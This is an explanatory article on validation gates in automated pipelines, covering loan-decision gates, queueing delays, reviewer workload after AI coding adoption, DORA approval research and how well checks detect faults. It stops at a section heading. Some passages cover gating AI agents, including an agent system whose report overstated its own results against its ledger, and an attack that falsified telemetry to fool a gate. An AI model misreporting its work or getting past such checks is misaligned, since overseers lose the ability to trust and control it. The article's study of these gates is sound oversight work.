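# Validation gates in automated decision pipelines: how they slow decisions and why their findings are sometimes ignored

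## What is a validation gate, and what can it do to a decision?

A validation gate is a checkpoint in an automated decision pipeline where a validator tests the pipeline's work before it takes effect. The pipeline is a chain of programs that turns inputs into decisions with little or no human action on any single one. It may grant loans, send debt notices to benefit claimants, place trades or release software. The validator is a person, team, outside body or program independent of the pipeline. A finding is the validator's recorded statement that something is wrong or unproven.

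Validation gates come from several fields. Banks adopted them for the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. American supervisors issued guidance on the risks of such models in April 2011, and its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), generally places validation before a model's first use. Software companies put gates into the pipelines that automatically build, test and deploy their code. *AgentAssay* (2026) extends these gates to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks and that can behave differently from one run to the next. AI developers also test models before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats deploying agents as a governed stage, with criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing them.

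### One loan application, two places to check it

Suppose a woman applies online for a $9,000 loan to replace her car, and nobody at the lender reads her application. She enters her income, rent and other debts in a web form. One program confirms her identity and another fetches her credit record. A statistical model uses all this information to estimate how likely she is to default, and a pricing rule uses that estimate to either refuse the loan or set an interest rate and make an offer. If she accepts the offer, a final program pays out the money.

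The applicant is fictional, but the arrangement is common. Upstart, an American lending marketplace, reported that 91% of its loans were fully automated in the quarter to June 30, 2026. Upstart defines this as requiring no human involvement by the company from the first rate request to funding, or to approval for car and home-equity loans. The company's own figure covers only completed loans, so it leaves out refusals.

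A release gate comes well before the woman applies, and each new version of the lender's credit model must pass it once before use. A validator can run the new version on several years of old applications, compare its estimates with what those borrowers went on to do, and decide whether the lender may use it. A decision gate sits between the pricing rule and the payout, and every application must pass it while the pipeline runs. There, a separate program might compare the income the woman typed with the deposits in her bank account.

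Release gates and decision gates catch different faults. A release gate can show that a model underestimates default among, say, self-employed drivers, because that pattern only appears across thousands of cases. A decision gate will probably miss the pattern, but it can detect an error in a single application that a release gate cannot, such as an extra zero the applicant added to her income.

### What a check can lead to

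A check can let the application pass, let it pass with a warning, send it back to an earlier step for correction, send it to a person, or stop it. Few gates use all five results. The gate in *AgentAssay* has three (deploy, block and manual review), and an inconclusive test leads to manual review. The paper's rationale is that teams may prefer a human decision to a halt on every unclear result. In a similar scheme from *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated tests may go into production, and one that passes fewer than 80% may not. Anything in between needs approval from a human operator with the right level of authority. Sending work back takes little effort when a program can redo it. For example, *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes checks that make language-model agents regenerate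 their output.

Mortgage lending provides an example of most of these results. Fannie Mae (2025), the government-sponsored company that buys home loans from American lenders, runs automatic checks on the property appraisals that lenders submit through an online portal. Its November 2025 guide for the older of its appraisal formats sorts the messages into warnings, overridable messages and fatal ones. A warning does not change the submission's status. An overridable message changes the status to "Not Successful" until the lender submits a corrected appraisal or requests an override, which is a decision to go ahead despite a negative result, and picks a reason from a list. A fatal message requires a corrected file. It may surprise an outsider that the lender gets only a warning if the appraiser's licence had expired before the appraisal, while a licence from the wrong state stops the submission.

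A blocking gate stops the pipeline after a negative result until someone with authority acts. An advisory gate reports the result while the pipeline continues. A check can change from one type to the other without changing what it looks for. With its *UCDP Change Notification 01262015* (2014), Fannie Mae turned 21 appraisal messages from warnings, which the portal had overridden automatically, into hard stops that required the lender to act. However, in November 2025 a lender could request an override of any hard stop specific to Fannie Mae. According to Fannie Mae, the override changes the status to "Successful", but the flag and the message stay on display next to the lender's reason.

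The same company also runs a purely advisory check. Its automated underwriting program shows a "potential red flag" message when, for instance, a lender has resubmitted a loan so many times that someone may be manipulating the data. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022), these messages do not affect the program's recommendation about the loan.

Sometimes a gate produces no result because the check crashed, timed out, or lacked the data it needed. A fail-closed gate then holds the work, while a fail-open gate lets it through. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a fail-closed readiness score for AI agents. If evidence on a required dimension is missing, the agent cannot be released until someone supplies it. The appraisal portal does something similar, though Fannie Mae does not use the term. During a technical fault, a submission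 stays "In Progress", and the portal processes it once the fault is over.

A blocking gate can still fail open. For example, a lender might stop every loan that its income check flags but pay out every loan that arrives while the check is down. The lender's records for that period would contain no negative results.

### Why a high score cannot offset a failed check

Most gates run several checks, and somebody has to decide how to combine the results. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, took up this question after an AI agent system produced a flawed research package. Its evidence ledger supported 60 points and a failed certificate, but its report listed 100 points and a "Gold Path". Every automated check had passed because each file was well formed on its own and no check compared the report with the certificate. Another package from the same system received a 100-point tier despite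 having four gaps and no completed dossiers.

Liu's answer is an acceptance rule for the release as a whole:

Accept(G) = (g₁(G) ∧ g₂(G) ∧ … ∧ gₙ(G)) ∧ (q(G) ≥ θ)

G is the release, including all its files and the relations between them. Each g is a mandatory check, equal to 1 if the release passes and 0 if it fails. The quality score is q, the lowest acceptable score is θ, and ∧ means "and". If the release fails any mandatory check, the expression is false regardless of q.

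Two invented versions of the credit model show the effect. Version A predicts default better than version B but sometimes refuses an applicant without giving the reason the lender requires. For comparison, the table also includes a weighted average in which the quality score counts for 70% and each of the three checks counts for 10% (100 points for a pass, 0 for a failure).

| | Version A | Version B |
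|---|---|---|
| Every refusal comes with a reason | fail | pass |
| The tested file is the file for installation | pass | pass |
| Training data hold nothing from after the loan decision | pass | pass |
| Quality score (minimum 80) | 96 | 83 |
| Weighted average (minimum 80) | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| Result by weighted average | accept | accept |
| Result by Liu's rule | reject | accept |

When the scores are averaged, version A loses ten points for its missing reasons but more than makes up for them with better predictions. It can't do this under the conjunction, which requires it to pass every check.

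Some methods fall in between. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the maker of the software that computes the readiness score, combines four dimensions (evaluation, context, compliance and governance) using a geometric mean, which a low value reduces more than it would an ordinary average. An agent that scores 95 on three dimensions and 20 on the fourth has an ordinary average of 76 but a geometric mean of 64. That could still clear a threshold of 60, so the score also has a cap. If the agent triggers any hard block, such as a prohibited use or a critical safety failure, its final score stays below the threshold for review, however high the mean. In those cases, the cap has the same effect as Liu's rule.

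The rule is simple logic, but it is not yet known whether it improves releases. Liu has not compared the full scheme with existing checks, and the three systems behind it all come from one research programme. The rule protects only against faults that somebody thought to declare. Where policy permits, a person may override it by accepting the risk of one exact version of a release, but may not quietly relax the checks on signatures or on the truth of the evidence. A lender that adopts the rule still has to choose which checks should be mandatory. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* requires at minimum that a mandatory check's results separate the outcomes that the gate exists to separate. A check may detect exactly what it is named for and still fail this requirement if what it detects has no bearing on whether the product works for its users.

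### What "independent" can mean

The least demanding kind of independence is a separate execution path. In Liu's scheme, the generating program proposes a decision, and a validator with its own version number reads the same ledger and policy. The validator works out the decision again without using the generator's decision code, then compares the two answers. This catches a report that contradicts its own ledger. Liu notes that "separate" refers only to the path and does not imply a different author or organisation, either of which would be stronger evidence.

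Someone other than the developer is less likely to repeat the developer's mistakes, but the benefit is smaller than one might expect. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites experiments in which separately developed versions of the same software failed together more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Two programmers working from the same specification can misread the same part of it.

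Having the validator and the developer report to different managers addresses incentives more than errors. If both report to a manager who has promised a launch date, a finding is bad news for all three. A validator from another organisation has less stake in the launch date, although the developer's firm may still pay the validator and choose which files the validator sees.

A validator can be independent in all these ways and still rely on the developer's evidence. Xia tested the consequences in a simulated electricity grid, where a gate decides whether solar installations may export more power without pushing the voltage over its limit. Gates usually use the same estimate of the grid's condition as the AI agent making the request. When an attacker falsified the telemetry behind that estimate, such a gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even with a standard test for bad data. A gate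 that took its own readings from electricity meters outside the attacker's control approved 3.1%.

The loan pipeline has the same weakness. If an applicant adds an extra zero to her income on the web form, an outside auditor who uses that figure to recalculate whether she can afford the repayments will get the same result as the lender's program and miss the error. Her bank deposits are better evidence of her income because she did not enter them herself.

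### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Percentages like Xia's answer one of two questions that anyone should ask about a gate. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the gate flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. In an invented batch of 1,000 loan decisions, of which 50 are faulty, the counts might look like this:

| | Gate flags | Gate passes | Total |
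|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound decisions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. The two rates need to be read together, since a gate that flags everything detects every fault. They don't directly show how often a flag is correct. The gate clears nine in ten sound decisions, but a reviewer who opens the 135 flagged files will find nothing wrong in 95 of them, about 70%. That proportion rises when faults are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 decisions were faulty and both rates stayed the same, the gate would flag 8 faulty decisions and 99 sound ones.

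Xia reports the share of unsafe requests that the gate approved, 3.1%, which corresponds to a detection rate of 96.9%. The false alarm rate was 22%, but Xia had deliberately placed the requests near the voltage limit, and every safe request that the gate rejected lay within 1% of it. The same gate would presumably raise fewer false alarms on a more ordinary mix of requests, so it makes sense to check which requests a gate was tested on before comparing its rates with another gate's.

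False alarms also add up across mandatory checks. If a release has to pass ten checks, and each independently fails 2% of sound releases, then about 18% of sound releases (1 − 0.98¹⁰) will fail at least one. If a lender makes every check mandatory for safety, its staff may spend much of their time on overrides.

Good rates in a test don't show how long a gate will delay an applicant or a new version of the model in daily use. They also don't show whether its criteria fit this year's applicants or only those who applied when the criteria were written, or whether anyone has to act on its findings.

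## How much does a gate slow a pipeline?

A gate can make every loan applicant wait longer without reducing the number of loans the lender makes. When a gate runs in series, the next step cannot start until the check is over, so the gate always adds latency (the time one decision takes). It lowers throughput (the number of decisions the pipeline completes in an hour) only when it is the slowest step.

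Suppose the lender receives 90 applications an hour and approves them all. Its identity program can handle 400 an hour, its credit-record program 300 and its payout program 120. The lender now adds an income check before the payout. If the check can handle 200 applications an hour, the pipeline's maximum is still 120, because the payout program is slower. If the check can handle only 100, the maximum falls to 100, but the lender still completes 90 loans an hour because only 90 people apply. If the check can handle only 80, the lender completes 80 loans an hour and the queue for the check grows by ten applications every hour. Applicants wait longer in every case, but the lender completes fewer loans only if the check can't keep up with demand.

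The lender can avoid some of the added latency by running the income check alongside another step. If fetching the credit record takes three seconds and the income check takes two, running both at once takes three seconds, the same as the fetch alone. An advisory gate can also run after the payout, which adds no latency, but any warning then comes too late for that loan.

A release gate delays new versions of the credit model rather than applicants, because the old version goes on making decisions while validators spend three weeks on the new one. The effect of the delay depends on how much better the new version is. If it would prevent ten bad loans a week, the lender makes 30 more bad loans during validation. If it has a serious fault, validation may prevent much greater losses. Release gates also have a limited throughput. If the lender's modellers finish a version every two weeks and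 its validators can test one every three, either versions pile up or the modellers start to bundle several changes into each version.

### Why a queue forms before the gate is full

A gate that can check 100 applications an hour can still develop a queue when it receives only 90 an hour. There would be no queue if one application arrived every 40 seconds and every check took exactly 36 seconds. But several people may apply in the same minute, and some checks take longer than others. The gate falls behind in busy minutes and can't work ahead in quiet ones, because the next applications haven't arrived yet.

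The simplest mathematical model of this is the single-server queue, in which one checker handles one item at a time. If λ is the average number of applications that arrive per hour and μ is the number that the gate can check per hour, the mean time an application spends at the gate, including its own check, is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

With μ = 100 and λ = 90, W is a tenth of an hour, or 6 minutes. The check takes 36 seconds on average, so the application waits for the other 5 minutes and 24 seconds.

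Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, connects this time to the number of applications at the gate:

L = λ × W

L is the average number of items at the gate, including the one being checked. In the example, L is 90 × 0.1, or 9. A manager who knows that 90 applications arrive each hour and that nine are at the gate on average can also use the law to calculate that each spends an average of six minutes there, without timing any of them.

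The formula for W follows from Little's law, L = λW. When a new application arrives, an average of L others are already at the gate. Each of them takes 1/μ hours to check, and the new one takes another 1/μ, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Substituting λW for L and solving for W gives W = 1/(μ − λ). In the example, the nine applications ahead and the new one each take 36 seconds to check, for a total of 6 minutes.

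The delay depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals, so it grows very quickly as the gap closes. These are the results for a gate that can check 100 applications an hour:

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time at the gate | Mean number at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.1 minutes | 0.8 |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 99 |

Five more arrivals an hour make little difference to the time spent at a gate that already receives 45 an hour, but they double it at a gate that receives 90.

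Little's law requires only that the averages settle down over the period in question and that everything entering the gate eventually leaves it. The formula for W requires much more. It assumes that applications arrive independently at a constant average rate, which stays below capacity long enough for the queue to settle into a steady pattern. It also assumes that the queue can grow to any length and that nobody gives up waiting. Finally, checking times must follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short, a few are very long, and the time already spent on a check doesn't help predict how much remains.

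Real gates can be faster or slower than these assumptions imply. If every check took exactly 36 seconds and only the arrivals were random, the mean time would be 3.3 minutes instead of 6. If checking times varied more than in an exponential distribution, the mean would be above 6 minutes. A gate with plenty of capacity over a whole day may still fall behind if most people apply in their lunch hour. The formula is therefore more reliable for showing how delay grows with load than for predicting how long a particular lender's applicants will wait.

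A gate that runs close to capacity also recovers slowly from an outage. If the income check is fail-closed and breaks down for an hour, 90 more applications are waiting when it restarts. New ones keep arriving at 90 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only ten an hour and takes about nine hours to clear. If the gate could process 180 applications an hour, clearing the backlog would take one hour.

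### Second checks and skipped checks

Many gates send faulty work back for correction and then check it again. Suppose that 5% of checks end this way. Of every 100 checks, only 95 finish with an application, so the gate can in effect handle 95 applications an hour instead of 100. If p is the share of checks that send an application back, the mean total time at the gate, over all of an application's visits, becomes:

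W = 1 / (μ(1 − p) − λ)

With p = 0.05, the mean time is 1/(95 − 90) hours, or 12 minutes. This is double the 6 minutes it takes with no returns, even though 95% of applications still need only one check. At a return rate of 10%, the gate has to make 90/0.9 = 100 checks an hour, which is its entire capacity. It has no spare capacity to recover from busy minutes, so the queue grows without limit.

The formula assumes that a returned application goes to the back of the queue and is as likely to fail on its second visit as on its first. It also counts only time at the gate, so if an applicant needs two days to find a missing bank statement, those two days are left out.

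False alarms use up a gate's capacity just as real faults do. The gate in the earlier batch of 1,000 loan decisions flagged 135, of which 40 were faulty. The mean time would be 10 minutes if the gate sent back only the faulty 4%, but if it sent back everything it flagged, it would have to make about 104 checks an hour, which is more than it can.

Checking fewer decisions shortens the delay. If the lender sends only half of its applications through the gate, 45 arrive each hour and the mean time falls to 1/55 of an hour, about 1.1 minutes. That is a reduction of more than 80% for the applications the gate still checks, and the others do not wait at all. However, if the lender picks that half at random, half of the faulty applications will never be checked. A lender under pressure to speed up will be tempted to skip checks, because the faster service is visible at once and the missed faults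 may take months to appear.

### How long automated checks take

Developers of automated gates have measured delays from billionths of a second to several seconds. The fastest gates compare a few fields with a fixed list of rules. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes a gate that decides whether a user may open a page on a protected system. A program writes the user's role and permissions, the requested page and up to eight rules into a 75-byte block. The gate reads the block once and accepts the request if at least one rule permits it and the user has not made too many requests recently.

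In the worst case, the check took 17 nanoseconds with 8 rules and 992 nanoseconds, just under a microsecond (a millionth of a second), with 512. Iammongkol and colleagues measured this on one laptop-class processor, over a million calls, with the data already in the processor's fast memory. They timed only the check, not the programs that read the web request and look up the user's role. For comparison, they cite a benchmark of general-purpose policy engines, which support richer rules about how users and resources relate to one another. Its median times were roughly 4 to 11 microseconds for Cedar and 76 to 676 microseconds for Open Policy Agent. The machines and tasks were different, so the gap is weak evidence about which design is better.

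Part of this gate's speed comes from work done before anyone uses it. The researchers' tools generate the gate's code together with a proof that it accepts exactly the requests the rules permit. The proof took about 19 seconds for 8 rules. The computer ran out of memory on 32 rules in one piece, so the researchers split larger sets into groups of eight. The proof for 512 rules then took nearly 17 minutes. An administrator can change what a rule says without a new proof, but has to run the tools again to protect a new page. The design in effect moves work from a decision gate, where every user would wait for it, to a release gate, where only the administrator waits.

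A developer's timing of a gate may cover only a small part of what happens there. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes software that scores how risky AI agents are and accepts outside updates to its scoring weights. Each update must pass four gates. The median times were 17 microseconds to check the update's digital signature, 1.5 to check that it had not expired, 442 to confirm that it would only make the scoring stricter, and 428 for approval by a human operator.

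The 428 microseconds is the time the software takes to file an update as "pending", and excludes the wait for an operator to approve it. Quadri measured all four gates on one workstation with a small database held in memory, and expects the two slower checks to take a few milliseconds on a full database server. These gates examine changes to the scoring policy, not each action an agent takes, so the figures don't measure how much KYA would delay an agent at work.

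A separate load test of the same software illustrates Little's law. Twenty programs writing to the database at once completed a total of about 1,800 operations a second. Dividing the 20 operations in progress by 1,800 a second gives a mean of about 11 milliseconds per operation. One common type of write had taken a median of 7.3 milliseconds without competition. The comparison is rough because the test mixed several types of write, but Quadri attributes the difference to contention. Throughput stopped rising beyond 20 programs. If 40 programs had to share the same 1,800 operations a second, each operation would take about 22 milliseconds, so the extra programs would add latency without increasing throughput.

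Checks that call for judgment take longer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate in which a panel of language models votes on changes that an AI agent proposes to a company's cloud systems, such as deleting old backups or opening a firewall. Each model has its own role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and changes that could do more damage go to larger panels. The median delay was 1.45 seconds with two models, 2.36 with four and 4.12 with seven.

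The models work at the same time, so seven take less than three times as long as two. Adding models increases the computing much more than the delay. A panel of two used about 8,100 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per change, while a panel of seven used about 82,700. He and Yu measured these times on 400 artificial changes in a single prototype that was already warmed up, so a busy production system might well be slower.

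They also compare the panel with human review, but they assumed the 12-minute median for human review and did not time any reviewers. The comparison therefore can't support a claim that the panel is a hundred or more times faster than people.

| What the gate checks | Measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a page, 8 rules | worst case | 17 nanoseconds |
| Access to a page, 512 rules | worst case | 992 nanoseconds |
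| Expiry date of a policy update | median | 1.5 microseconds |
| Digital signature of a policy update | median | 17 microseconds |
| Whether a policy update only tightens the rules | median | 442 microseconds |
| Infrastructure change, two language models | median | 1.45 seconds |
| Infrastructure change, seven language models | median | 4.12 seconds |

Whether a delay of four seconds matters depends on the pipeline. A program that places trades within milliseconds could not use such a gate on each trade, but a loan applicant who has just spent ten minutes on a web form would hardly notice it. A queue is also unlikely to form, because the seven-model panel could handle about 870 applications an hour even if it took them one at a time. With 90 applications an hour, the single-server formula gives a mean time of about 4.6 seconds, including half a second of waiting. A second panel would double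 the lender's capacity but would not make an individual check faster.

### What happened when reviewers' workload doubled

Human review takes longer, and its capacity is harder to determine because people can change how thoroughly they review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared version.

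The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests and of each developer's use of AI coding tools. They compared the change in each developer's monthly output after starting to use the tools with the change over the same months for colleagues whose use stayed the same. Because developers started at different times, the comparison can separate the effect of the tools from changes that affected the whole company at once. This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but developers chose when to start and how much to use AI. The main analysis covered the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, including 113 who never adopted the tools.

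Monthly output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. How much of this came from AI is less certain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a typical developer's output by 46%. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. Whatever the cause, the load per reviewer roughly doubled, because the company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

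In the single-server queue, doubling the arrivals from 45 to 90 lengthens the time at the gate from 1.1 minutes to 6, and a gate that is already busy more than half the time can't keep up if arrivals double. Delays at the company grew at first. He and colleagues tracked the time merged changes took from a developer's first saved work to merging. The 90th percentile peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026.

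That recovery did not come from faster reviewing. For changes on which a human reviewer had written a comment, the equivalent time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and in 2026 it was still about 73. The monthly figures are noisy, but over the same period the company sent far fewer changes through this kind of review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
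| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Like the lender when it sends only half of its applications through the gate, the company let some changes skip the slow queue. Those changes finished quickly, which lowered the overall figure, but the queue itself stayed slow.

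Among people who still reviewed changes, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The queueing formula treats μ as fixed, but human reviewers can raise it by approving more changes with less scrutiny. A manager who looked only at throughput would conclude that the gate's capacity had doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading of a simple change or a glance at a complicated one, and the company's records do not show which.

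Changes that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests more discussion rather than more rework. The company assigned the labels itself, and AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways that the adjustment missed, so AI authorship itself may not explain the extra time.

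Reverts, in which someone undoes an earlier change, do not suggest that the lighter review let more faults through. They declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and they did not rise as a share of a developer's own pull requests after that developer started using AI. Reverts are a more useful measure than the share of pull requests merged because they happen after the merge. The merged share fell from 91% to 85%, but this alone does not show that the gate became stricter, because merging depends partly on the reviewers, and the company had replaced many of them with programs during the same period.

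He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it seems to show no more than that. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and fixes it by undoing the change, so the count misses code that works but is hard to maintain, and security holes that nobody has found yet. The review figures are also company-wide trends without a comparison group, and the company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on what developers could spend on the tools. Other companies may have had less extra work to review, or fewer ways to avoid reviewing it.

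### Approval by people outside the team

An older line of research is about whether software teams do better or worse when someone outside the team has to approve their changes. It comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google that surveys people who develop and run software. The outside approver is often a senior manager or a change advisory board, which is a committee that meets to consider proposed changes.

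Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a passage on external approval from *Accelerate*, the 2018 book by three of the programme's leaders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. According to the passage, organisations with external approval took longer to get changes to users, released software less often and recovered from failures more slowly. External approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. The book concluded that such approval was worse than having no approval process at all.

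DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) linked a better approval process to improvements in speed and stability and to less burnout. In a passage reproduced by Redgate, a database software company, the report again found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. The data also supported the hypothesis that additional approvals slow the process, teams respond by releasing larger batches less often, and more releases then fail. The report advised organisations to move from heavyweight external approval to review by colleagues.

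The programme has kept this position in later material. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide on its website, repeats that external approval harms delivery performance and that its research found no link with fewer failures. The guide says many organisations have such a process because regulations often require someone other than the author to approve each change. A colleague on the same team could satisfy that rule as the guide words it. A later version of the programme's core model, a diagram of the practices that DORA connects with good performance, includes "streamlined change approval" among the technical ones, but the diagram is a summary and contains no new measurements.

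The batch explanation is plausible, as a simple example shows. Suppose a board meets once a week and a team finishes 20 changes between meetings. A change that is ready at a random moment waits three and a half days on average, even if the board then approves it in five minutes. Faster reviewers would not help, because the delay comes from the meeting schedule. The team then releases all 20 approved changes together. If each change independently has a 2% chance of causing a failure, the chance that the batch contains at least one bad change is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the team had released the changes one at a time, 2% of its releases would have failed. An organisation that counts failures per release would therefore see its failure rate rise sharply, although the developers made no more mistakes than before. When a release failed, engineers would also have to look for the cause among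 20 changes instead of one.

A change that waits for Thursday's meeting is obviously delayed, but a correlation can't show how much of the difference between slow and fast organisations is due to approval. A bank with decades-old systems may release software slowly because any change could break something else, and it may have an approval board for the same reason. It would probably still be slow without the board. Poor performance could also lead a company to require outside approval, for example after a series of failed releases. In both cases, a survey would show a correlation between outside approval and slow delivery. The 2018 book's claim that outside approval "certainly slows things down" and the guide's reference to a "negative impact" go further than such data allow.

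The missing correlation with failed changes is open to a similar objection. Suppose that, without outside approval, 20% of changes would fail at companies with fragile systems and 15% at companies with modern ones. If only the companies with fragile systems set up approval boards, and the boards caught a quarter of the bad changes, the failure rate there would fall to 15%. A survey would then find the same rate in both groups and no correlation with approval, even though the boards were preventing one failure for every 20 changes.

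A better test would follow organisations that abolish their boards at different times. It would compare the change in each team's delivery times and failures with the change over the same period in teams that still have a board. He and colleagues used this design to study the adoption of AI tools. It would control for fixed differences such as old systems, but an organisation that abolishes its board may well introduce automated tests in the same month. Researchers would then need to find teams that had made only one of the two changes.

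## How can one tell whether a gate's checks detect anything?

A finding is a good reason to stop a pipeline only if the check behind it flags faulty items more often than sound ones. If the lender's income check flags 30% of faulty applications and 30% of sound ones, an alarm gives the lender no information, and stopping applications at random would work just as well. The difference between the two rates is a simple measure of this:

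J = detection rate − false alarm rate

A perfect check has a J of 1, and a check whose alarms are unrelated to faults has a J of 0. The lender can't calculate J from the check's log, which shows how many applications the check flagged but not which ones were faulty. Someone has to find that out separately, for example by asking for payslips from a sample of both flagged and unflagged applicants.

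### Thirteen checks on one AI agent

Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, made this comparison for an AI agent that builds interactive programs from users' written requests. The agent was already in use, and the question was which of its checks were good enough to become mandatory. Static checks read a build's source code, while runtime checks open the build in a web browser and test how it behaves. An AI judge separately scores each build.

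Xu counted a build as broken if the judge failed it or a user reported that it did not work. A build was acceptable if it had passed the judge, someone had published it, and nobody had complained. The runtime checks covered 550 builds, of which 235 were broken, and the static checks covered 350, of which half were broken. These are the results for seven of the 13 checks:

| Check | Broken builds flagged | Acceptable builds flagged | J |
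|---|---|---|---|
| Script errors (runtime) | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 | 0.220 |
| Engine metadata (static) | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 | 0.166 |
| Version pinning (static) | 29 of 175 | 15 of 175 | 0.080 |
| Editable schema (static) | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 | −0.006 |
| Interaction test (runtime) | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 | −0.019 |
| Manifest against page (static) | 0 of 175 | 5 of 175 | −0.029 |
| Blank screen (runtime) | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0 |

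When someone tests 13 checks at once, a useless one may look useful by luck. If all 13 were useless and each independently had a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Xu corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 13, the next by 12, and so on, and requires the result to stay below 0.05. A check's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the check were useless. The correction raised the p-value for engine metadata from 0.0004 to about 0.005, which passes, and the one for version pinning from 0.035 to 0.39, which fails.

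Only script errors and engine metadata remained significant after the correction. Version pinning and the manifest check were significant on at least one statistical test before the correction, but not after it. The manifest result was also in the wrong direction, since the check flagged five acceptable builds and no broken ones.

For the other nine checks, Xu could not distinguish the difference in flag rates between the two kinds of build from zero. Three of them flagged at least 96% of both kinds, three flagged a similar minority of both, and three never flagged anything. A larger sample might reveal a difference for the checks that flag a minority, but a check that flags nearly every build can't flag one kind much more often than the other. As a blocking gate, the editable-schema check would have stopped 349 of the 350 builds.

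The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. They include the AI judge's own mistakes, and users who received a build late in the sampling period had less time to complain. If these errors are unrelated to the checks, they make a good check look worse than it is. A check with a low J might also catch a rare fault that no other check catches, which Xu's method can't show because it tests each check alone. Xu used a convenience sample of builds from one system over a short period, so other systems may have a much higher share of useful checks.

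### Why most alarms from a good check can be false

In Xu's sample, 63 of the 78 script-error alarms (81%) were correct, but Xu had chosen the builds so that 43% were broken. The check flags 26.8% of broken builds and 4.8% of acceptable ones. If 10% of builds were broken in daily use, it would correctly flag 0.1 × 26.8% = 2.7% of all builds and wrongly flag 0.9 × 4.8% = 4.3%. About six alarms in ten would be false, even though this check had the highest J of the 13.

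If π is the share of items that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For script errors, this reaches one half only when about 15% of builds are broken.

Xu also tried a narrower version of the script-error check, which counts only errors that the program failed to handle. This is how it compares with the two checks that survived the correction, for 1,000 builds of which 100 are broken:

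| Check | J | Broken builds flagged | Acceptable builds flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script errors | 0.220 | 27 | 43 | 62% |
| Script errors, unhandled only | 0.163 | 17 | 3 | 15% |
| Engine metadata | 0.166 | 33 | 144 | 82% |

The narrower check and engine metadata have almost the same J, but they differ greatly in the share of their alarms that are right. J gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of detection, even though a point of false alarms affects nine times as many builds when there are nine acceptable builds for every broken one. J is therefore useful for discarding checks that detect nothing, but the share of right alarms is a better guide to which of the others should be allowed to block. The narrower check's figure is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm among 315 acceptable builds.

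Some faults are much rarer than one in ten. Scientific conferences have begun to screen submissions for references invented by a language model, after an audit found some in 53 papers accepted at one conference in 2025. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that do this screening and took 2% as a realistic share of invented references. One language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected 48% of the invented references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones, so about 16% of its flags would be right. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 91% but wrongly flagged 15%, so about 11% of its flags would be right. DeepSeek-V3.2 also detected 91% but wrongly flagged 70%, so fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be right. Most of the invented references were made for the test, and the false alarm rates changed with the wording of the instructions, so these figures are more useful for comparing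 programs than for predicting a conference's workload.

At the Chinese technology company Tencent, a program scans each code change for possible bugs before the change is added to the codebase. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined 433 of the program's alarms and classed 328 of them, or 76%, as false. The share was above 90% when the researchers included cases they had discarded from the dataset. Staff needed 10 to 20 minutes to inspect each alarm, so if nine alarms in ten are false, they spend 100 to 200 minutes to find each real bug. The share is high partly because companies tune such programs to miss as few bugs as possible.

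### When a skipped check counts as a pass

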